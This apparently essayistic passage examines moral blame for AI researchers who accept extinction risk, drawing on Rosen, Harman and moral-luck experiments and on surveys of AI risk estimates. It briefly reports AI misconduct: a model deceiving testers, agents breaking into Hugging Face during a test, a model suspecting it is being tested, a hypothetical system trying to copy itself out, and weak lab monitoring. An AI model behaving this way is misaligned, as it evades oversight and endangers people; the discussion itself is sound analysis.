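Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have each argued that ignorance excuses people far more often than we think. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, starts with Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. Ed is to blame for trespassing if the boundary was well marked and he carelessly missed the signs, but not if he watched for signs and somehow missed them anyway. He could have looked up the boundary at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence doesn't require that of someone out for a walk.

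Ed's case suggests that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. This plausible principle starts a regress. Suppose the optimist puts the risk at 0.1% because they never opened an internal report about how the model had deceived its testers. Leaving the report unread is what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a benighting act, one that leaves a person unaware that what they do later is wrong. On this principle, we can blame the optimist for the launch only if we can blame them for leaving the report unread. But perhaps they didn't realize that this was wrong either, because they thought such reports were the safety team's business. That would excuse them for not reading it, unless they were to blame for thinking so.

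The optimist runs out of excuses only if at some point they did something they knew to be wrong. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009) explains that Rosen's second step is that we rarely have sufficient grounds for confidence that a wrongdoer was akratic. Together, the two steps imply that we can rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame for anything.

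Rosen could agree with Clifford that the shipowner is guilty if the owner knew he shouldn't be stifling his doubts. But if the owner thought he was sensibly overcoming a silly worry, and wasn't to blame for thinking so, Rosen would have to excuse him, while Clifford would still find him guilty.

This line of argument can also help the pessimist, who knew the risk, because Rosen thinks that the excuse covers mistakes about morality too, a view he later defended in print in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He supposes that President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but believed it was right after reviewing the decision as scrupulously as its gravity required. If so, Rosen says, Truman did something terribly wrong but is not to blame for it, and agent-regret is therefore the proper response. The pessimist might likewise believe, after careful thought, that a 10% risk is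 worth taking to cure every disease.

On Rosen's view, the optimist could therefore be excused for a mistake about the risk, and the pessimist for a mistake about ethics. Only a third researcher, who thinks the work is wrong and does it anyway, would clearly be blameworthy. This is a strange result, because that person might be the most honest of the three.

One way to resist it is to deny that moral ignorance excuses. In *Does moral ignorance exculpate?*, Harman (2011) accepts that someone who spoons cyanide into a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, may be blameless. But she thinks many people who act wrongly are blameworthy even though they believe they are doing nothing wrong and have managed their moral beliefs properly. On one version of this idea, being aware of whatever makes the act wrong is enough for blame. The pessimist knows that the project may kill people who never agreed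 to it, and so can deserve blame without believing that the act is wrong.

Harman's objection doesn't apply to the optimist, because the optimist is wrong about a fact. FitzPatrick's objection in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) might apply. He argues that we can blame people for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness and a dismissive attitude to other people's arguments, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. This holds even if they never knew they were doing wrong. *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia* supports this kind of reply by arguing that people can have the capacity to meet reasonable standards of inquiry even when they aren't akratic.

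FitzPatrick's reply seems right about ordinary cases. A driver who texts at the wheel isn't innocent just because they have never thought about whether it is dangerous. It is harder to say how guilty such people are. Goodrich, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, defends the moderate view that people who are to blame for their ignorance bear some blame, but not necessarily full blame, for what they then do. This would make the optimist less blameworthy than the pessimist, other things being equal.

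Rosen's own examples are also less helpful to AI researchers than they first appear. He excuses a Sumerian lord who owned slaves when nobody had ever objected to slavery, because it would have taken a moral genius to see that it was wrong. He contrasts the lord with Thomas Jefferson, who was confronted with the case against slavery. People who build advanced AI today are much closer to Jefferson in this respect. The arguments that AI is dangerous are easy to find, and some of their own chief executives accept that the danger is real.

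### Why honest estimates look worse

Suppose three colleagues work on the same project. The first reads all the evidence, concludes that the risk of AI replacing humanity is 10%, says so publicly and keeps working. The second reads none of the evidence and says 0.1%. The third reads all of it, privately believes 10%, and publicly says 0.1%. A judge who relies on their public statements will find the first reckless and the other two innocent, although only the first was both careful and honest.

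The liar is easier to judge, since emails and private notes may eventually reveal what they believed. The colleague who read nothing really does believe the risk is 0.1%. If we blame people only for the risk they thought they were taking, we reward them for not finding out. A company could protect its whole staff from blame by discouraging them from making estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar objection to the view that only conscious thoughts count, which is that we could then escape blame by never thinking about whether what we were doing was wrong.

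This matters because society needs to hear the high estimates. In 2025 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urges people to say what they believe about the danger. In the discussion below it, he gave an example of the frankness he wanted: someone saying that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that they are trying to build it anyway because they expect to do it better than the next company. A government would learn a lot from such a statement, but a later judge would be tempted to treat it as an admission of guilt.

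Treating the failure to inquire as a fault of its own solves the problem only if that fault is serious enough. If leaving the report unread is a minor lapse, like missing a training course, the optimist is still blamed far less than the pessimist, and everyone still has a reason not to inquire.

Avoiding evidence about a risk is sometimes at least as serious as knowingly taking the risk. Someone who avoids the report because they suspect it contains bad news is willing to go ahead whether the true figure is 10% or 50%. The pessimist at least looked, and might have stopped if the figure had been 50%. On Talbert's view, which bases blame on how much regard people show for others, the person who avoided the report could well be the worse of the two.

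The reply is weaker for someone who never thought to ask. They showed too little concern for the people they were endangering, but they didn't decide to endanger them. It is weakest for an optimist who read as much of the evidence as the stakes warranted and honestly misjudged it. That person deserves little blame for underestimating the risk. A judge shouldn't simply replace an optimist's 0.1% with the 10% that the evidence supported, because this would treat honest misjudgment and wilful blindness alike.

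A better rule uses the probability the person would have assigned if they had inquired as carefully as the stakes required. If that probability is 10%, someone who carelessly believed 0.1% shouldn't get the full benefit of that belief. How much of the benefit they lose depends on why they didn't inquire. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can know for sure what a person would have concluded from a report they never read. But under this rule, people can't improve their position by avoiding the report.

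This rule doesn't make the pessimist innocent. Candour counts in their favour, because it is better than deceit and gives other people a chance to object. If the shipowner had told the emigrants that the ship had a one-in-ten chance of sinking, some of them would have stayed at home. People who are told that an AI project carries the same risk can protest, but they can't avoid the risk by staying out of the project.

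### An argument between commenters

Some commenters on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argued about whether AI workers' own beliefs excuse them. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, called for moral stigma against people in the industry, including those who do safety work there. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that most lab employees are not unusually bad people. He argued that taking such a job usually breaks no moral rule, because these employees don't believe their work does the harm Miller thinks it does.

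That is close to the belief-relative standard. Drake Thomas also gave an unusually frank example of the candour problem. He said that he works on making Anthropic's models more capable because he thinks this lowers existential risk overall, but that he saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. A colleague who had never considered the question would have had no such damaging estimate to report.

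Another commenter objected that ignorance of the consequences often doesn't absolve people. The commenter argued that if you work hard to elect a politician who then causes thousands of deaths, or for a company that turns out to be a scam, you bear some responsibility for helping to repair the harm. These examples seem right about what people owe afterwards, but if the politician fooled everyone, they don't show that the campaign worker deserves blame, any more than Williams's lorry driver does.

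Even so, Drake Thomas agreed that it was very reasonable to accuse people at major labs of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and thought this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. He still thought most people would share that failing by default. Someone replied that most people don't commit it, because they don't take jobs with so much power over everyone else. That seems correct, since we hold only people who actually fly to a pilot's standard of care, even though many others would be careless pilots.

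Miller answered that AI workers can't plead ignorance, because most of them have already heard the arguments and their own bosses admit the danger. Miller moves too quickly from hearing an argument to accepting it, since someone may consider a good argument fairly and still reject it. But after so much public discussion, few people at a leading lab could credibly say that it had never occurred to them to ask about the danger.

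### What survival proves

The shipowner was confident mainly because the ship had always come back. The lucky researcher can similarly argue that the project can't have been very dangerous, because humanity is still here. The strength of this argument depends on the numbers.

Suppose that before the launch there were even odds that the risk was 20% or 0.1%. The overall estimate was then about 10%. If the risk was 20%, humanity had an 80% chance of surviving, and if it was 0.1%, a 99.9% chance. Survival was likely either way, so it tells us little. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the risk was 20% falls from 50% to

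(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 44%

and the overall estimate becomes

0.445 × 20% + 0.555 × 0.1% ≈ 9%

People in the lucky researcher's world who say that events have proved the worriers wrong are therefore justified in lowering their estimate only from about 10% to about 9%. They will probably lower it much more because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was bound to happen.

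A long run of safe results is better evidence. If ten projects had the same unknown risk and humanity survived all of them, the probability that the risk was 20% each time would fall to about 10%, and the estimated risk per project to about 2%. This is some defence of the shipowner, who had many past voyages as evidence. But ships wear out, so a record of past voyages is partly a record of damage. Each new AI system is usually more capable than the last, so surviving ten weaker systems may be little evidence that the eleventh is safe.

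Even 9% is the wrong figure for deciding how much blame the researcher deserves, because the researcher couldn't have known that humanity would survive. If a later judge used the lower figure, people could improve their defence by taking the gamble and winning. The 9% is useful for deciding how worried to be about a second project of the same kind.

### Whether survivors may learn anything from surviving

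Some researchers doubt that survivors can lower their estimate even that far. If the project had killed everyone, nobody would be left to ask how dangerous it had been. Anyone who does ask will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was 0.1% or 20%.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this worry mainly for natural disasters. They imagine a supervolcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and a 10% chance that humanity survives if it does. Survivors who look back at such a period will find an eruption with probability

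(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11 ≈ 9%

so their records make eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are. The error grows as the disaster gets deadlier. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence at all in estimates based on the historical record. Applied to the AI example, this suggests that survivors should stay at 10%.

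Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a long history with no fatal eruption, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and knows everything Jack knows about Earth's past. Jill would have been there to find out if life on Earth had ended, so its survival is ordinary evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence. The only difference that might matter is that he couldn't have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas thinks it doesn't matter, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on what other evidence we could have had.

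He also explains why the opposing argument is tempting. For any given rate of eruptions, survivors will tend to find fewer of them in their past. But their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. These two effects cancel out, and *Anthropic Shadow* accounts for only the first.

Toby Crisford reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an example about Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You point your gun at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If surviving told you nothing about which gun you had, switching guns for a second round would be no worse than keeping the same one. But people who always switch survive both rounds only about once in 1,000 games, because they are sure to use the dangerous gun once. People who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the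 time. A commenter who defended the opposite view has since withdrawn the argument.

Crisford can rescue the original argument only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. The second assumption is hard to justify, and it is unclear what "the same point" would even mean for aliens.

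The critics seem to be right, so survivors may lower their estimate to 9%. The dispute hardly matters after a single project, when the choice is between 10% and 9%, but it would matter much more after ten projects, when the choice would be between 10% and 2%. It also concerns only disasters that leave no observers. If AI systems had taken control and left people alive, those people could have noticed, so anyone who finds that humans are still in charge can treat this as ordinary evidence about the risk.

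### Learning why nothing happened

Survivors can learn far more about a risk by finding out why they survived than from the fact that they did. Ćirković and colleagues argue that Earth's survival so far can't show that we are safe from a passing star or black hole, but that knowing which objects are near the solar system, and how heavy they are, could show this persuasively. Such evidence would be just as good for a Martian, so its value doesn't depend on who is right about observer selection.

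Something similar could happen with an AI project. Years after the launch, engineers might work out exactly how the system made decisions and find that it couldn't pursue any goal for longer than a few minutes. They could then conclude that it could never have taken over, and lower their estimate of the danger from 9% to almost zero.

An investigation could also raise the estimate. Suppose the engineers find that the system tried to copy itself to outside computers and failed only because it mistyped an address. If such a near miss is 30 times as likely when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.1%, the probability that the risk was 20% rises from 44% to 96%, and the estimated risk rises from 9% to about 19%. A judge who knew only that nothing had happened would still estimate 9%.

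A good explanation of why the system was harmless settles the fact-relative question, but it may not help the researcher. If the crucial test results were available before the launch, the evidence never supported an estimate of 10%, and a judge should accept that going ahead was less dangerous than it seemed. But a pessimist who ignored those results, believed 10% and launched anyway would, like Dorfman, still have been willing to do something much worse than the evidence indicated. If people could have discovered the explanation only by running the system, the researcher launched without it and can't use it as a defence. The same applies to the shipowner if a surveyor finds every plank of the hull sound after the ship returns.

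## What AI researchers and companies have said the chance is

The two researchers in the original example know that their project carries a 10% risk. Nobody has such a figure for a real project. A later judge would have to work out what the evidence supported, and what a given researcher believed, from what people in the field wrote at the time, and they had written a great deal about the risk by the end of 2026.

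### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The outcome described is close to AI replacing humanity, but it also includes cases where nothing replaces us, such as an AI-designed pandemic that leaves no working machines behind.

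The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Half put the risk at 5% or less, so the median better shows what a typical researcher believed. But if we considered all of them equally credible, the natural way to combine their opinions would be to average them, which gives 16.2%. Someone who defends a launch by saying that experts put the risk at only 5% gives little weight to the most worried experts.

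The answers also depend on the wording. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the general version and for one covering only the next 100 years, but 10% for one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent as forecasts, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the danger easier to imagine. Wording can matter even more for questions about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median estimates of when AI will match people at work differed by more than 69 years, depending on how the question described that milestone.

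Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. An excess of worried respondents can't explain that figure. AI Impacts still sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

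Self-selection can make a big difference in other settings. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the average answer before the event was 50.5%. Familiarity with AI safety may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who knew least about it were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

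In a larger survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI, and another 4% named alignment and control. This seems at first to contradict the findings above. Far more named malicious use or misinformation, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online, collected in June and July 2024 after 99,516 people were invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which counts only the responses used.

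But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think AI is to end humanity. Someone can put the chance at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which they see every day. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They may be right, but a judge deciding whether someone took an unreasonable risk needs at least a rough idea of how big the risk seemed.

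Newer figures are scarce. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the FAQ. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. They could want this because they fear for jobs or democracy, so the result doesn't show how likely they think it is that AI will replace humanity.

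In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the extinction question to 241 language models instead of people. As the title suggests, their estimates were about the same as those of our two researchers. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from what people have written, so a judge shouldn't count their answers as 241 independent opinions. The study still used the 2023 survey for its human comparison, and anyone judging a launch in 2026 would have to guess how much researchers' opinions had changed since then.

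### The 2023 statement and what its signers say now

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. After signing, none of them could plausibly say the danger was unforeseeable, which may matter legally as well as morally.

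The statement gives no probability, though. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sincerely sign it, since a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is well worth reducing. The statement also doesn't mention that some of the signers were building AI. A signature shows that a person took the danger seriously in 2023, but not how large they thought it was or whether they thought their own company was adding to it.

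Some of the signers have been more specific elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%. That could include a terrible war that humanity survives, so his figure for replacement might be lower. The paper also quotes Altman, who wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

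By 2026 the same people were talking less about percentages and more about the speed of AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis agreed at that year's World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower development, but doubted an international agreement was feasible. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can prepare.

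Employees were blunter in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 people at frontier AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that progress. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

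Someone judging the signers later could use these remarks to defend them or to blame them. The signers warned the public of the danger and asked for help in slowing down, which the owner of Clifford's ship never did, but they also kept building AI. They say no company can safely stop alone, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on both companies and countries. If that is true, it excuses an engineer at a small company more than the head of one of the companies that set the pace.

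### What individuals have estimated

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, including those of the computer scientists Yann LeCun, the lowest at less than 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, the highest at 99.9%. It warns that some people on the list mean extinction by "doom", while others mean permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. The list gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", which is vaguer than the other definitions.

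Such lists sometimes give different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, at 10–20%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which appeared a month later, puts him at 50%. Someone could honestly give both figures, the higher one from their own reasoning and the lower one after allowing for colleagues who disagree. A judge applying the belief-relative standard would then have to decide which figure was the person's belief.

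The clearest statements come from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate is much more useful for judging blame than most such figures, because he specified the outcome and the time frame, and because he stayed at the company.

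Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

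It is hard to tell whether these public figures are typical. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their worry. But reporters have little reason to quote an engineer who thinks the risk is 0.1%, so press coverage may exaggerate how worried the field is as a whole.

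Some experts still reject the warnings altogether. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that advanced AI will soon kill us "irresponsible". He argues that today's systems improve particular components under human direction, and that nobody has shown that this can turn into a self-sustaining explosion of intelligence. His argument is mainly about that route to catastrophe and does little to rule out the gradual kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't require such an explosion.

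The disagreement gives an optimist at an AI company some defense against blame, since serious people shared their view. But an optimist who noticed that experts disagreed and picked the most comforting view would be reasoning much like the shipowner. They would need a reason to think that LeCun was right and Hinton was wrong.

### The companies' own risk reports

Companies also assess the danger from their own models, which is closer to what a judge needs. Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that people didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026.

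METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

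The next assessment had a similar weakness. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as low. But *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a Help Net Security report, notes that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

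Anthropic's "low" and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are consistent, because the company was assessing the models it had, while Hubinger was talking about everything anyone might build in the next ten years. A researcher who helped to release a model in July 2026 could reasonably cite the report, and METR's partial agreement with it, in their defence. That defence would be weaker for someone whose work also sped up the development of later, more capable models, because METR's main reason for agreeing would disappear as the models improved.

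### Who experts think should act

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how dangerous various AI risks were and who was responsible for them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts rated seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly all of the 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. For most risks, members of the public and other people affected by AI received only 2 or 3.

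Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings mainly measure who should act and who is able to, rather than whether AI developers are to blame. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire brigade has the duty and the equipment to put the fire out, but the arsonist deserves the blame. Similarly, a regulator who did everything possible to prevent a catastrophe could still deserve a 5. Causal influence is closer to blame, but Williams's lorry driver shows that people can cause a terrible harm without being to blame for it. The ratings also apply to whole groups, so they don't distinguish a reckless executive from a careful engineer.

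A judge could still use the study against a developer who claimed to have thought safety was somebody else's job, because experts in the field didn't think so.

The study's experts on average saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as usual, and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, either of which humanity would survive. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

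### From AI as a whole to one project

Even a perfect survey would leave a judge a long way from the case of one researcher. Most of the figures are for AI as a whole. Suppose that the total risk of replacement is 10%, and that 100 projects contribute to it equally and independently. Then the risk from each project is

1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.1%

That is still an enormous risk to impose on other people, but it is about a hundredth of the total. The risk could also be very uneven, with 99 of the projects harmless and the last one carrying the whole 10%. Surveys can't show which is true, and most of the people who answered them couldn't tell either.

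A person's own contribution to the risk is separate from their estimate of it. Hubinger works on making AI safer, so he may be reducing the 10% chance he warns about, while someone with a much lower estimate may be increasing the danger. A judge also couldn't assume that an engineer believed the chance was 5% just because that was the median, since individual estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. To find out what the engineer believed and what their evidence supported, the judge would need the project's test results and whatever the engineer wrote about them before the launch, most of which companies keep private.

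## Experiments on how people judge lucky and unlucky risk-takers

A later judge with every email and test result would also know how the project turned out, which the researchers didn't. Psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects people's judgments since at least the 1960s. They have found that people tend to judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly, which is called the outcome effect. Much of this effect seems to come from mistakes about how likely the bad outcome was.

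### Knowing how the war ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about real but unfamiliar events. One described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students also read a final sentence, often false, saying how the war had ended. All the students then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, given the information in the passage. Students who hadn't read an ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%.

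In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students gave an ending a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average rise was about 11 percentage points. Learning that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for unlikely endings.

He then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. This barely helped. The average rise was still about 9 points, and it was about the same when students tried to guess the answers of people who hadn't known the ending. A judge could sincerely promise to ignore the result of an AI project and still be influenced by it.

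Hindsight affects memory too. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months afterwards, the same people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed hadn't. A researcher who put the risk of replacement at 10% might honestly remember, years after a safe launch, having put it much lower. Notes from the time would be better evidence of what the researcher believed than a later interview.

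Researchers have published more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, according to Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight bias* (2012), but the effect may be modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's original work and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size of Cohen's *d* = 0.60. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. One of the failures, a 2025 preprint by Seda and colleagues titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. The other, from 2024, has a summary with almost the same wording,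 so the two failures may not be independent.

### An operation with an 8% risk

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether results affect people's judgments even when they already know the probability. They asked 20 American undergraduates about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

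The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Each student rated both versions, along with other medical cases. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of all the matched pairs, the failed one higher in only 9%, and the two equally in the rest.

This experiment is closer to the case of our two researchers than most of the others, because the risk is known and close to 10%. But the patient gets the benefit as well as the risk, and the students rated how good the decision was, not how much blame anyone deserved.

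The earlier study of the heart case had only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The effects were large (*d* between 0.77 and 1.1). Even people who said that the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision lower when the patient died (*d* = 0.64).

### Beliefs, harm and punishment

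How much the result matters also depends on what the experimenter asks. In a 2008 paper, the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that results strongly affected how much blame and punishment people thought someone deserved, but hardly affected whether they thought the action was wrong or permissible. He suggested that we judge actions by two processes, one based mainly on what the person believed and wanted, and the other based also on the harm they caused. If he is right, many people would say that our two researchers acted equally wrongly but would want to punish the unlucky one more.

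Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe proposed in 2010 that much of the difference in blame between lucky and unlucky risk-takers comes from false beliefs. A parent who leaves a child near a bath believes the child will be safe. If the child drowns, the belief was false, and people may think it was less justified than the same belief held by a parent whose child was fine. Young, Nichols and Saxe found that this explained part of the difference in blame, though the outcome also seemed to affect blame directly.

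Their proposal implies that if an AI system replaced humanity, any survivors might blame a researcher who had said it was safe more than one who had given a 10% chance of disaster, even for the same launch, because the disaster would prove only the first researcher wrong. The second would still have to explain why they took the risk.

### Anna, Beth and the bath

The most direct test of the philosophers' assumptions uses a version of Nagel's bath case. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery describe Anna, who is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

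In one experiment, 196 people each read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both and rated them separately.

| Judgment | Effect of the result when people read one case (*d*) | Effect when they read both (*d*) | Share who rated Anna and Beth equally after reading both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
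| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read only one story blamed Anna more than Beth, as Nagel would expect. When people could compare the two mothers, nearly nine in ten blamed them equally, but more than a third of people still wanted different punishments for them.

Kneer and Machery found much the same with a toymaker who buys paint from a company that has previously had problems with lead. He believes the problem is over and doesn't test the paint. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other nobody is hurt. Of the 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally, but only 55% gave them equal punishment. The toymaker's case is closer to that of an AI company that skips a safety test, though he endangers only his customers.

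To find out why people who read one story were harsher on Anna, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people further questions. Those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read that he was fine. They also agreed more strongly that the mother *should* have believed an accident was likely, so the bad result made her seem more negligent. It didn't make her seem more reckless, because they didn't think she had known or believed more about the danger.

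In the toymaker case, a statistical analysis suggested that the outcome affected blame by changing how probable people thought the harm had been and how negligent they thought the toymaker was. When these judgments were controlled for, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame, though it still affected punishment. Such an analysis can't show whether these judgments came before the blame. People may have been angry with the toymaker and then raised their estimate of the risk to justify their anger.

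Other studies suggest that negligence is very important. In experiments by Nobes and Panagiotaki, a man kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. People's judgments depended substantially on how negligent they thought he was, and only slightly on which of the two he killed. *They should have known better* found that most people punished a driver severely only if both the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad. Nagel's driving examples follow the same pattern, except that he thought it applied to blame as well as punishment.

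### Whether the equal ratings refute moral luck

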